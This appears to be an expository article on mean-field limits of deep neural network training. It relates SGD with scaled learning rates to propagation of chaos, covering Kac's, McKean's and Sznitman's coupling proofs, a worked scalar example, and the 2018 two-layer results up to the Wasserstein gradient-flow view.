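# Mean-field limits of deep neural network training and propagation of chaos across layers

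## Wide networks as systems of particles

A neural network computes a function using layers of simple units, called neurons, connected by a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function fits a set of examples, and each weight's change depends on the current values of the others. A mean-field limit replaces these coupled changes with a simpler description. If every layer averages over a large number n of neurons, a single neuron has almost no effect on the average, and under suitable conditions the averages lose their randomness as n grows. The network's behaviour during training then approaches the solution of equations that do not depend on n.

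The idea comes from the theory of gases, where each molecule responds to the combined effect of many others. Its central notion, propagation of chaos, is that if particles start out statistically independent and each interacts with the rest only through their average, any fixed number of them stay nearly independent at later times when n is large. Mathematicians proved this for networks with a single layer of neurons around 2018. In deeper networks, most weights belong to two neurons at once, a difficulty that gases do not have.

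### Layers, weights and gradient descent

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system in terms of four components: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. All four are explicit, so the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of their interaction.

Take an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and a target output y, here a single number. A neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. In the simplest architecture, n neurons stand between input and output. Neuron i has a vector $w_i$ of incoming weights and one outgoing weight $a_i$, and the network computes

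$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

This is a two-layer network, since it has two layers of weights, although it has only one hidden layer of neurons and some authors therefore count it as one layer. The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of layers of weights. (Real networks also add a constant, the bias, inside each σ. The formulas here leave it out.)

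A four-layer network has three hidden layers. With n neurons in each, it computes

$$h^{(1)}_j=w_j\cdot x,\qquad h^{(2)}_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n W^{(2)}_{kj}\,\sigma(h^{(1)}_j),$$

$$h^{(3)}_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n W^{(3)}_{ik}\,\sigma(h^{(2)}_k),\qquad f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\sigma(h^{(3)}_i).$$

*Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2020) studies this form, with a separate width for each layer. The forward pass is the layer-by-layer computation of f(x) from x.

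Training starts from random weights. A loss function ℓ(y, f(x)), for instance half the squared error, measures how far the output lies from the target. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example (x, y) at random, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little way against its derivative. For a weight θ the step is

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\,\ell'\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta},$$

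where η is the learning rate and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The chain rule gives the derivatives one layer at a time, beginning at the output, and this computation is the backward pass.

### Why the learning rates must grow

The factors 1/n in the forward pass reappear in the backward pass. Write $g$ for n times the derivative of f with respect to a neuron's weighted sum h. For the four-layer network the chain rule gives

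$$g^{(3)}_i=a_i\,\sigma'(h^{(3)}_i),\qquad g^{(2)}_k=\sigma'(h^{(2)}_k)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W^{(3)}_{ik}\,g^{(3)}_i,$$

and $g^{(1)}_j$ follows from the $g^{(2)}_k$ in the same way. These are averages again, so they are at most of order one when the weights are of order one. The derivatives with respect to the weights themselves are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}=\frac{\sigma(h^{(3)}_i)}{n},\quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial W^{(3)}_{ik}}=\frac{g^{(3)}_i\,\sigma(h^{(2)}_k)}{n^2},\quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial W^{(2)}_{kj}}=\frac{g^{(2)}_k\,\sigma(h^{(1)}_j)}{n^2},\quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}=\frac{g^{(1)}_j\,x}{n}.$$

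The derivative of f(x) with respect to a weight in the first or last layer is of order 1/n. For a weight in a middle layer it is of order 1/n², because the weight's effect is averaged twice, first over the n inputs to its neuron and then over the n neurons in that layer. If the learning rate η does not depend on n, the movement of each weight therefore vanishes as n → ∞. The combined effect of these movements on f(x) vanishes too. One step changes f(x) by an amount proportional to η times the sum of the squared derivatives. The first and last layers contribute order 1/n to this sum (about n terms of size 1/n²), and each middle layer contributes only order 1/n² (n² terms of size 1/n⁴).

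The remedy is to multiply the learning rate by n in the first and last layers and by n² in the middle layers. Mean-field scaling combines these higher rates with averages and weights of order one. Nguyen (2019), in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, builds the same factors into the backward pass of a three-layer network. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use rates smaller by a factor of n and take on the order of n steps per unit of time, which is equivalent when the widths are equal. Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura (2019), in *A Mean-Field Limit for Certain Deep Neural Networks*, interpret the orders 1/n and 1/n² as separate time scales and avoid the mismatch by leaving the first and last layers untrained.

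Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also tested the rates on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 500 neurons, with an average in every layer. Its test accuracy reached a high level with the scaled rates but stayed very low with ordinary SGD. The experiment confirms the arithmetic above, but it used only one network size, so it doesn't show whether training approaches a limit as the width grows.

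Dividing by √n instead of n changes how the network trains. Suppose the initial weights of a two-layer network are independent with mean zero, so that the sum divided by √n is still of order one. Each derivative is now of order 1/√n, and the squares of the roughly n derivatives sum to order one. An ordinary learning rate therefore changes the output visibly while moving each weight only by about 1/√n. The network fits the data although its features, the outputs of its hidden neurons, barely change. To leading order, f is then linear in the weights, and training amounts to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) contrasts this kernel, or "lazy", regime with mean-field descriptions, in which the representation changes. *The Hidden Width of Deep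 ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) recalls an earlier argument that the kernel regime is suboptimal because it lacks feature learning. The maximal update parametrization (μP) achieves feature learning with larger random weights, so the factor 1/n is not strictly necessary in every layer.

### One neuron, one particle

In a two-layer network, collect the weights of neuron i into $\theta_i=(a_i,w_i)$ and write $\varphi(x;\theta)=a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ for its contribution. With the learning rate raised to ηn, the factor n cancels and the training step becomes

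$$\theta_i\;\leftarrow\;\theta_i-\eta\,\ell'(y,f(x))\,\nabla_\theta\varphi(x;\theta_i).$$

All n neurons follow this rule, and each depends on the others only through the average f(x). So each neuron is a particle, its position is the list of its incoming and outgoing weights, and training time corresponds to physical time.

The empirical measure $\hat\mu$ is the probability distribution that gives each of the n positions weight 1/n. The output is an integral against it,

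$$f(x)=\int\varphi(x;\theta)\,\hat\mu(d\theta),$$

so the numbering of the neurons is irrelevant to what the network computes. At the start of training the positions are independent draws from some distribution μ₀, and the law of large numbers applies: an average of n independent draws with finite variance differs from its expected value by about 1/√n. A wide network therefore begins close to a deterministic function.

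After one step this argument fails. Every neuron has moved by an amount that contains f(x), and f(x) depends on every neuron, so the positions are no longer independent. They are still exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when somebody relabels them, because the initial draw and the training rule treat all neurons alike. Exchangeability gives the exact identity

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n q(\theta_i)\Big)=\frac1n\,\mathrm{Var}\,q(\theta_1)+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(q(\theta_1),q(\theta_2)\big)$$

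for any function q with finite variance. If that variance stays bounded, the first term on the right disappears as n grows. (Here is the simplest reason why proofs in this subject need bounds on the moments of the weights.) The average over neurons becomes deterministic exactly when the covariance between two neurons goes to zero.

A mean-field theorem addresses whether the trained network approaches a deterministic limit and which weights become independent of each other. For a two-layer network, the identity makes these nearly the same question. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) answers both by proving that the empirical measure converges to the solution of a partial differential equation and that the trained parameters become asymptotically independent. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (2026) starts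 from a later version of this convergence result, by Descours, Guillin, Michel and Nectoux, in which each SGD step uses a fresh small batch of examples. The classical way to prove independence is a coupling, which compares each real particle with an ideal one that interacts only with the limiting distribution.

The word "chaos" in "propagation of chaos" means this independence. Mark Kac introduced the term in the kinetic theory of gases. In a different literature, "chaos" means sensitivity to the input: a network with random, untrained weights is chaotic if the difference between two nearly equal inputs grows from layer to layer. Both literatures also use the term "mean field", so they are easy to confuse. The bibliography of *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) lists both "Topics in propagation of chaos", which uses the first sense, and "Mean field residual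 networks: On the edge of chaos", which uses the second.

### Weights that belong to two neurons

In the four-layer network the training step for a weight in the second layer, with the rate raised to ηn², is

$$W^{(2)}_{kj}\;\leftarrow\;W^{(2)}_{kj}-\eta\,\ell'\,g^{(2)}_k\,\sigma(h^{(1)}_j).$$

One factor comes from neuron k, where the connection ends, and the other from neuron j, where it begins. The natural particle is now the single weight. The layer has n² weights, but their movements are linked because all weights in row k share the factor $g^{(2)}_k$ and all weights in column j share $\sigma(h^{(1)}_j)$.

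A neuron in a middle layer has n incoming weights. If each particle were a neuron with all its weights, its position would gain coordinates as the network widened, and the empirical measure of these particles would have no fixed space to converge in. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos give this as one reason why the method for two-layer networks does not carry over.

The symmetry is also weaker. Renumbering the neurons of the second hidden layer permutes the rows of $W^{(2)}$ and the columns of $W^{(3)}$ together, and leaves the output unchanged. If the initial weights are independent and identically distributed, any rearrangement of the n² entries of $W^{(2)}$ leaves their joint distribution unchanged. After a single training step, this generally holds only for permutations of whole rows and whole columns. Each hidden layer has its own group of permutations, and neighbouring groups act on the same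 weights, which is what Nguyen and Pham (2021) mean in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* when they write that exchangeability in multilayer networks is not obvious in advance.

### Independence within a layer, between layers and along the depth

In a deeper network, some weights within a layer remain dependent however wide the network becomes. In the networks of Araújo and colleagues, a weight $W^{(2)}_{kj}$ follows, in the limit, a trajectory determined by its own initial value and by the first-layer weights $w_j$ of the neuron where it begins. Two weights that leave the same neuron j share $w_j$, so they remain dependent. However, any fixed number of randomly chosen paths from input to output, each made up of one weight from each layer, become independent as n grows, because in a wide network they almost surely have no weight in common.

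Araújo and colleagues proved that the joint distribution of the weights along one path through the network splits into independent pieces. The first two weights form one piece, the last two form another, and each weight in between is independent of all the others. For four layers this leaves two independent pairs. The layers still influence each other's motion, but they do so through averages that no longer fluctuate, and these create no statistical dependence because they are not random. Nguyen and Pham found the same effect in networks of at least four layers with independent, identically distributed initial weights. If the initial biases are constant, different middle layers evolve independently of each other. They treat this as a degeneracy caused by how the initial weights are drawn. Their theorem also covers correlated initial weights, for which the network still has a deterministic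 limit but its layers need not be independent.

Very deep residual networks involve independence between successive layers, and there it does a job that width does elsewhere. A residual network carries a state h from layer to layer, and each layer, or block, adds a small correction to it. With L now counting the blocks and M the units (neurons, for instance) in each block,

$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+\frac{1}{LM}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi(h^{\ell-1},z^{m,\ell}),$$

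where $z^{m,\ell}$ are the weights of one unit. The final state has collected LM small contributions, and the averaging can take place across the blocks instead of inside them. Chizat proved that the training of such a network approaches a deterministic limit as L grows, for a state of fixed dimension, even with a single unit per block. The particles are then units in different layers.

The blocks of a residual network are not automatically independent, just as the neurons in a two-layer network are not. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) points out that, in networks without a nonlinear activation, the blocks are independent at the start but one gradient step couples them, since each block's update contains the initial weights of the others. Independence can also hold only conditionally. In *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026),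 Chaintron, Chizat and Maass let the dimension D of the state grow too, more slowly than LM. The states in their forward and backward passes become deterministic given the initial embeddings, which are the random matrices that map the input to the state and the final state to the output.

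## The coupling proof of propagation of chaos, 1956–1991

In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann wrote an equation for the probability distribution of one typical gas molecule instead of tracking every molecule. To derive it, he assumed molecular chaos, meaning that two molecules picked at random are statistically independent when the total number is very large. Physicists disputed this assumption because it seemed to break the reversibility of molecular motion, as Chaintron and Diez (2022) recount in *Propagation of chaos*. In 1900, David Hilbert made the matter a mathematical question by asking, in his sixth problem, for a rigorous passage from atoms to the laws of continuous matter.

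### What Kac wanted

In 1956 Mark Kac replaced Boltzmann's problem with an easier one. He set out to derive the spatially homogeneous Boltzmann equation, in which the positions of the molecules play no part, from a random process with many particles, according to *About Kac's Program in Kinetic Theory* (2011). His toy model tracks only the velocities and lets collisions happen at random, as Lukkarinen explains in *Generation and propagation of chaos*. When two particles with one-dimensional velocities v and w collide, the pair (v, w) rotates through a random angle α:

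$$v'=v\cos\alpha-w\sin\alpha,\qquad w'=v\sin\alpha+w\cos\alpha.$$

The rotation preserves the energy v² + w², although it does not preserve momentum. Let $f_n$ be the probability density of one velocity, $f_n^{(2)}$ the joint density of two velocities, and ρ the density of the angle, with ρ(α) = ρ(−α). In suitable units of time,

$$\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial t}(v)=2\iint\big[f_n^{(2)}(v',w')-f_n^{(2)}(v,w)\big]\,\rho(\alpha)\,dw\,d\alpha.$$

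This equation cannot be solved on its own, because its right side contains the density of pairs. The equation for pairs contains the density of triples, and so on up to n. If the pair density were a product, $f^{(2)}(v,w)=f(v)f(w)$, the first equation would become a Boltzmann equation for f alone. But every collision makes two velocities dependent, so Kac had to show that a density that starts as a product is again a product at each later time in the limit n → ∞. *Classical and Quantum Propagation of Chaos* (2001) records that he called this "propagation of the Boltzmann property". He proved it with series expansions that exist for his simplified collisions. The proof justifies Boltzmann's reasoning for a gas with random collisions, but not for molecules that follow Newton's deterministic laws.

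### Chaos for k particles

Kac also supplied the definition that the subject still uses. Take exchangeable particles $X^1,\dots,X^n$ and a probability distribution μ. The system is μ-chaotic if, for every fixed k and all bounded continuous functions $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_k$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb E\big[\varphi_1(X^1)\cdots\varphi_k(X^k)\big]=\prod_{i=1}^k\int\varphi_i\,d\mu.$$

Propagation of chaos means that if a system is $\mu_0$-chaotic at time zero, it is $\mu_t$-chaotic at each later time $t$, for some deterministic family of distributions $\mu_t$. A stronger version applies the same definition to whole trajectories, so the particles' histories become independent as well as their positions at a single time.

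With k = 1, the definition fixes only the distribution of a single particle. If all n particles sit at the same random point, drawn from μ, each has the right distribution, but any one of them determines the rest. Chaos for k = 2 excludes such cases and implies chaos for every k. It is also equivalent to convergence of the empirical measure $\hat\mu$ to the deterministic distribution μ.

Guérin (2026), in *Stochastic interacting particle systems*, proves this equivalence in a few lines. If the system is chaotic, the covariance of $\varphi(X^1)$ and $\varphi(X^2)$ tends to zero for every bounded continuous φ, so by the variance identity for exchangeable particles, the average of φ over the particles converges to ∫φ dμ. For the converse, the product of k empirical averages is itself an average over all $n^k$ ways to choose k labels. By exchangeability, each choice with k different labels has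 the same expectation, $\mathbb E[\varphi_1(X^1)\cdots\varphi_k(X^k)]$. Choices that repeat a label make up a fraction of at most k(k − 1)/n, which tends to zero for fixed k. So if each empirical average converges to the constant $\int\varphi_i\,d\mu$, this expectation converges to the product of those constants.

### McKean's equation

Henry McKean carried the idea from colliding particles to diffusing ones in 1966 and 1967. The simplest model of this kind, which Alain-Sol Sznitman later used as his "laboratory example", is

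$$dX^i_t=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n b(X^i_t,X^j_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

Here b(x, y) is the push that a particle at y exerts on a particle at x, and the $B^i$ are independent Brownian motions, which add random jitter. The starting points are independent draws from μ₀. If the particles become independent, the average over j should turn into an expected value. This suggests the limit equation

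$$d\bar X_t=\Big(\int b(\bar X_t,y)\,\mu_t(dy)\Big)dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t,\qquad \mu_t=\text{the distribution of }\bar X_t.$$

It is a McKean–Vlasov equation: the drift of one particle depends on that particle's own probability distribution. The density u(t, x) of $\mu_t$, if it exists, solves

$$\partial_t u=\Delta u-\mathrm{div}\Big(u\int b(x,y)\,u(t,y)\,dy\Big),$$

which is nonlinear because u multiplies an integral of itself. (Without the jitter, the term Δu drops out.) McKean's interest lay in this link between random processes and nonlinear differential equations. Rehmeier and Röckner (2022), in *On nonlinear Markov processes in the sense of McKean*, have since widened his notion to include Burgers' equation and the porous media equation.

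The McKean–Vlasov equation looks circular because the drift depends on the distribution of the solution, which in turn depends on the drift. The equation can be solved by iteration when b is Lipschitz, meaning that its change is at most a constant times the change in its arguments. One guesses a distribution for each time, solves the resulting ordinary stochastic differential equation, and uses the distribution of its solution as the next guess. On any finite time interval, the guesses converge to a single answer.

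McKean's own proof compared a system of n particles with a larger system of m particles instead of beginning with this equation, as Chaintron and Diez (2021) explain in the second part of *Propagation of chaos*. He gave the n shared particles the same starting points and Brownian motions in both systems. The mean-square distance between the two versions of particle 1 is then at most 1/n − 1/m times a constant that depends on the time horizon T. As n grows, the versions form a Cauchy sequence, so they converge.

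McKean still had to show that the limits for different particles are independent. The limiting path of particle 1 can depend on the other particles' starting points and noise only in a way that does not change when those particles are renumbered. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, a quantity with this symmetry is constant when it is built from infinitely many independent and identically distributed variables. The limiting path of particle 1 is therefore a function of only its own starting point and noise. McKean obtained the existence of the ideal particle as a by-product and identified its equation last.

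### Sznitman's comparison

Sznitman lectured on the subject at the Saint-Flour summer school in 1989, and his *Topics in propagation of chaos* appeared in 1991. He took the solution of the McKean–Vlasov equation as known and compared the particles with it directly. His proof is slightly shorter and more general than McKean's, and it became so popular that mathematicians sometimes credit McKean with it. Chaintron and Diez know of no synchronous coupling earlier than McKean's. The two publications in which McKean gave his argument are now hard to find.

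For each real particle $X^i$, define an ideal copy with the same starting point and the same Brownian motion:

$$\bar X^i_0=X^i_0,\qquad d\bar X^i_t=\Big(\int b(\bar X^i_t,y)\,\mu_t(dy)\Big)dt+\sqrt2\,dB^i_t.$$

This is the synchronous coupling. The ideal copies are exactly independent, since $\mu_t$ is deterministic and each copy uses only its own starting point and noise. It remains to prove that a real particle stays close to its copy.

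Subtract the two equations. The Brownian motions cancel, and adding and subtracting $b(\bar X^i_t,\bar X^j_t)$ splits the rate of change of the error $e^i_t=X^i_t-\bar X^i_t$ into two parts:

$$\frac{de^i_t}{dt}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j\big[b(X^i_t,X^j_t)-b(\bar X^i_t,\bar X^j_t)\big]}_{\text{stability term}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j\Big[b(\bar X^i_t,\bar X^j_t)-\int b(\bar X^i_t,y)\,\mu_t(dy)\Big]}_{\text{sampling term}}.$$

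The stability term measures how existing errors affect the drift. The sampling term is present even without existing errors, because n random positions never reproduce their distribution exactly.

We bound the sampling term first, holding the position of $\bar X^i$ fixed. The brackets with j ≠ i are then independent with mean zero. When we square the sum and average, the product of any two different brackets has expected value zero, because at least one has a label other than i. Only the n squares remain, with prefactor 1/n². If V bounds the mean square of each bracket up to time T, the mean square of the sampling term is at most V/n.

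For the stability term, suppose that b has Lipschitz constant Λ:

$$|b(x,y)-b(x',y')|\le\Lambda\big(|x-x'|+|y-y'|\big).$$

The stability term is then at most $\Lambda|e^i_t|$ plus Λ times the average of all the $|e^j_t|$. By exchangeability, every error has the same root-mean-square size $D(t)=(\mathbb E|e^i_t|^2)^{1/2}$, so the stability term contributes at most 2ΛD(t). Since D(0) = 0, the two estimates together give

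$$D(t)\le\int_0^t\Big(2\Lambda D(s)+\sqrt{V/n}\Big)ds.$$

D appears on both sides, and Grönwall's inequality removes it from the right. In the form needed here, the lemma states that if $D(t)\le\int_0^t(cD(s)+a)\,ds$ with c > 0, then D(t) cannot exceed the solution of y′ = cy + a with y(0) = 0, which is $(a/c)(e^{ct}-1)$. Setting c = 2Λ and $a=\sqrt{V/n}$ and squaring,

$$\mathbb E|X^i_t-\bar X^i_t|^2\le\frac{V}{4\Lambda^2n}\big(e^{2\Lambda t}-1\big)^2\le\frac{V}{4\Lambda^2}\cdot\frac{e^{4\Lambda T}}{n}\qquad\text{for }t\le T.$$

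The mean-square error is therefore of order exp(CT)/n, with C = 4Λ. Chaos follows because the first k particles lie close to k independent copies, with a total mean-square error of at most k times this bound. Chaintron and Diez also treat noise whose strength depends on the positions, and they bound the largest error over the whole interval. For noise of constant unit strength, they prove a sharper result, that the joint distribution of k trajectories differs from that of k ideal ones by at most $C(T)\sqrt{k/n}$ in total variation, which compares the probabilities of all events. The number k can then grow with n, as long as k/n goes to zero.

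### Where the assumptions enter

V is finite if the starting points have a finite second moment. The ideal particle then has a finite second moment up to any fixed time, and because a Lipschitz function grows at most linearly, the mean squares of the brackets are finite too. In McKean's theorem, as the review states it, the interaction is bounded, so V is finite without any condition on the starting points.

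The proof uses the global Lipschitz condition to bound the stability term with the same constant Λ at every position. A deep network has no such constant, because its drift multiplies weights from different layers. If the Lipschitz constant grows with the positions like $|x|^p$, the calculation produces expectations such as $\mathbb E\big[|e^i_t|^2\,|X^i_t|^p\big]$. A bound on $\mathbb E|e^i_t|^2$ does not control these, because the error might be largest when the particle is far from the origin.

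A theorem in the second part of the review repairs the argument by assuming much stronger moment bounds. It requires $\mathbb E\exp(\kappa|X^i_t|^{p'})$ and the same moment of the ideal particle to stay bounded, uniformly in n, for some κ > 0 and some p′ ≥ p. For p′ = 2 this is a sub-Gaussian condition. Inside a ball of radius R, the Lipschitz constant is of order $R^p$. The real and ideal particles lie outside the ball with probability of order $\exp(-\kappa R^{p'})$, and the proof can balance the two effects by letting R grow slowly with n. If p′ > p, the mean-square error is at most of order $n^{-(1-\varepsilon)}$ for any ε > 0, which is nearly as good as before. If p′ = p, the theorem gives only $n^{-\exp(-Ct)}$, so the guaranteed exponent decays over time. One must also prove the moment bound for the interacting particles, which cannot yet be treated as independent.

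The other weakness is that the bound grows exponentially with time. A bound of exp(CT)/n is informative only up to times T of order log n, and extending T by a fixed amount requires multiplying the number of particles n by a fixed factor. For some attractive interactions, Guérin presents bounds that do not grow with time. Guérin also contrasts coupling with compactness arguments, which show that the empirical measures have convergent subsequences and then that only one limit is possible. These arguments work for rougher interactions but give no rate of convergence.

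### A scalar example

A very small training problem has an exact solution. The output is the average $m=\frac1n\sum_i\theta_i$ of n scalars, and the loss is ½(1 − m)². The derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta_i$ is −(1 − m)/n, so with the learning rate raised by a factor of n, and in continuous time, every scalar moves at the same speed:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=1-m(t).$$

Let the starting values be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over i gives dm/dt = 1 − m, hence $1-m(t)=(1-m(0))e^{-t}$. The ideal particle moves at speed 1 − E[θ̄], and its mean starts at exactly 0. Integrating both speeds,

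$$\theta_i(t)=\theta_i(0)+(1-m(0))(1-e^{-t}),\qquad\bar\theta_i(t)=\theta_i(0)+(1-e^{-t}).$$

The difference is $-m(0)(1-e^{-t})$. Since m(0) is an average of n independent draws, its mean square is 1/n, and therefore

$$\mathbb E|\theta_i(t)-\bar\theta_i(t)|^2=\frac{(1-e^{-t})^2}{n}.$$

For the covariance of two particles, write s = 1 − e^(−t). Each $\theta_i(t)$ is $\theta_i(0)-s\,m(0)$ plus a constant, and m(0) has covariance 1/n with each starting value. So for i ≠ j

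$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_i(t),\theta_j(t))=-\frac{2s}{n}+\frac{s^2}{n}=-\frac{1-e^{-2t}}{n}.$$

The covariance is negative because the particles share one target. If particle 1 starts unusually high, it raises the average and brings the output closer to 1. This lowers the common speed, so particle 2 travels less far.

In this example b(x, y) = 1 − y depends only on y, so the constant in Grönwall's inequality is 1, and the general argument gives the bound (e^t − 1)²/n. For n = 100 the values are:

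| Time t | Mean-square distance to the ideal particle | Grönwall bound | Covariance of two particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.030 | −0.0086 |
| 2 | 0.0075 | 0.41 | −0.0098 |
| 5 | 0.0099 | 217 | −0.0100 |

At late times the typical distance to the ideal particle is 0.1, while the spread among the particles themselves is about 1. The Grönwall bound became useless much earlier. The error obeys de/dt = −e − m(0), and the −e term keeps it bounded, but a bound that uses only the size of the Lipschitz constant ignores the minus sign. If the sign of the interaction is reversed, so that each scalar moves at speed +m, the ideal particle stays at its starting point and the mean-square distance is exactly (e^t − 1)²/n, so the Lipschitz constant alone cannot give a better bound.

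The example also shows that convergence can fail when the starting values have no second moment. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for it to have a mean, the average of n draws has the same distribution as a single draw. The initial output is then as random for a million scalars as for one, and the trajectories do not approach a deterministic limit.

Even with finite variance, small covariances can matter in a sum over all n particles. The average m(t) has variance $e^{-2t}/n$, whereas the average of n ideal particles has variance 1/n at every time. For n = 100 and t = 1, these variances are 0.0014 and 0.0100. Any two particles are almost uncorrelated, but the roughly n² covariances together cancel most of the variance of the average. As t grows, m(t) settles at 1, while the average of 100 ideal particles keeps a standard deviation of 0.1.

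## Two-layer networks, 2018–2020

In April and May 2018, four groups independently treated the neurons of a wide two-layer network as interacting particles and derived the same limit, a McKean–Vlasov equation without Brownian noise. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, bounded the distance between SGD and the limit. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved convergence for networks with unbounded gradients but did not give a rate. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, used the limit to explain how gradient descent can reach a global minimum. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, also studied global convergence and derived an equation for the network's remaining error.

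### The drift and the continuity equation

Take half the squared error as the loss and average it over all examples. Since f(x) is the average of the contributions φ(x; θᵢ), expanding the square gives

$$R_n=\tfrac12\mathbb E[y^2]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nV(\theta_i)+\frac1{2n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^nU(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

$$V(\theta)=-\mathbb E[y\,\varphi(x;\theta)],\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E[\varphi(x;\theta)\,\varphi(x;\theta')].$$

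V is low where a neuron's output correlates with the target. U is high for two neurons with similar outputs, so it acts as a repulsion between them. Now differentiate with respect to the position of neuron i. The result is 1/n times the gradient of

$$\Psi(\theta;\mu)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\mu(d\theta')$$

at $\theta=\theta_i$ and $\mu=\hat\mu$. Raising the learning rate by n cancels the prefactor, and in continuous time each neuron obeys

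$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-\nabla\Psi(\theta_i;\hat\mu_t).$$

The drift depends only on the neuron's own position and the empirical measure. In the notation of the coupling proof, the effect of one neuron on another is $b(\theta,\theta')=-\nabla V(\theta)-\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\theta')$. SGD follows the same drift on average, because a step on one fresh example moves the neuron by $-\eta(f(x)-y)\nabla\varphi(x;\theta_i)$, whose expected value is $-\eta\nabla\Psi(\theta_i;\hat\mu)$. One unit of time therefore corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps.

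To pass from neurons to their distribution, take any smooth function q that vanishes outside a bounded set. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int q\,d\hat\mu_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla q(\theta_i)\cdot\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-\int\nabla q\cdot\nabla\Psi(\cdot;\hat\mu_t)\,d\hat\mu_t.$$

For a distribution with a density, integration by parts turns this into the continuity equation

$$\partial_t\mu_t=\mathrm{div}\big(\mu_t\,\nabla\Psi(\cdot;\mu_t)\big).$$

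Fluid dynamics uses the same equation to express conservation of mass, meaning that the mass in a region changes only by flow across its boundary. The equation does not contain the width n, and the empirical measure of a finite network solves its integrated version exactly, as long as training uses exact gradients in continuous time. The finite network then differs from the infinite one only in its starting point, which consists of n point masses instead of μ₀. Chizat and Bach prove their limit theorem in this form, as a statement that solutions with nearby starting points stay close over any finite time. SGD adds errors from the finite step size and the random choice of examples.

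### Gradient flow in Wasserstein distance

The continuity equation also describes a steepest descent, but in the space of probability distributions. Distance there means the Wasserstein distance

$$W_2(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\inf\,\mathbb E|\theta-\theta'|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the infimum runs over all joint distributions of a pair (θ, θ′) in which θ has distribution μ and θ′ has distribution ν. One can picture μ as a pile of sand and ν as the shape it should take. Moving a grain costs the square of the distance it travels, and $W_2^2$ is the cost of the cheapest plan. For two point masses, $W_2$ is simply the distance between the points.

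Write $R(\mu)=\tfrac12\mathbb E\big(y-\int\varphi(x;\theta)\mu(d\theta)\big)^2$ for the loss of a network with neuron distribution μ. Over a short time τ the continuity equation approximately carries out the step

$$\mu_{t+\tau}\approx\arg\min_\mu\Big\{R(\mu)+\frac{1}{2\tau}W_2(\mu,\mu_t)^2\Big\},$$

which is ordinary gradient descent with the Wasserstein distance in place of the Euclidean one. The loss falls at the rate

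$$\frac{d}{dt}R(\mu_t)=-\int|\nabla\Psi(\theta;\mu_t)|^2\,\mu_t(d\theta).$$

The output is linear in μ, so R is convex, but gradient descent can still stop far from the global minimum. The flow stops as soon as ∇Ψ vanishes wherever there are neurons. An algorithm that could delete neurons in one place and create them in another would find the global minimum, but gradient descent can only move neurons continuously. Mei and colleagues (2018) compare this with a gas that occupies two regions, neither of which can gain mass from the other as long as they stay separate.

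They constructed examples in which SGD succeeds and in which it gets stuck, using the task of distinguishing two Gaussian distributions with the same mean but different variances. The task's rotational symmetry reduces the continuity equation to a one-dimensional equation for the length of the weight vectors. With 800 neurons and 40 input dimensions, histograms of these lengths during SGD closely matched the equation's numerical solution. For monotone activations of a suitable type, they proved that SGD comes close to the optimum when the dimension is high enough. With a non-monotone activation, they ran SGD from two different initial weight scales, and one run reached a low loss while the other got stuck at a high one. The reduced equation tracked both runs.

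The equation of Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden connects this picture with kernel regression. Suppose that y is a function of x, and let $u_t(x)=y(x)-f_t(x)$ be the remaining error. Differentiating the output along the flow gives

$$\partial_tu_t(x)=-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[H_{\mu_t}(x,x')\,u_t(x')\big],\qquad H_\mu(x,x')=\int\nabla_\theta\varphi(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\varphi(x';\theta)\,\mu(d\theta).$$

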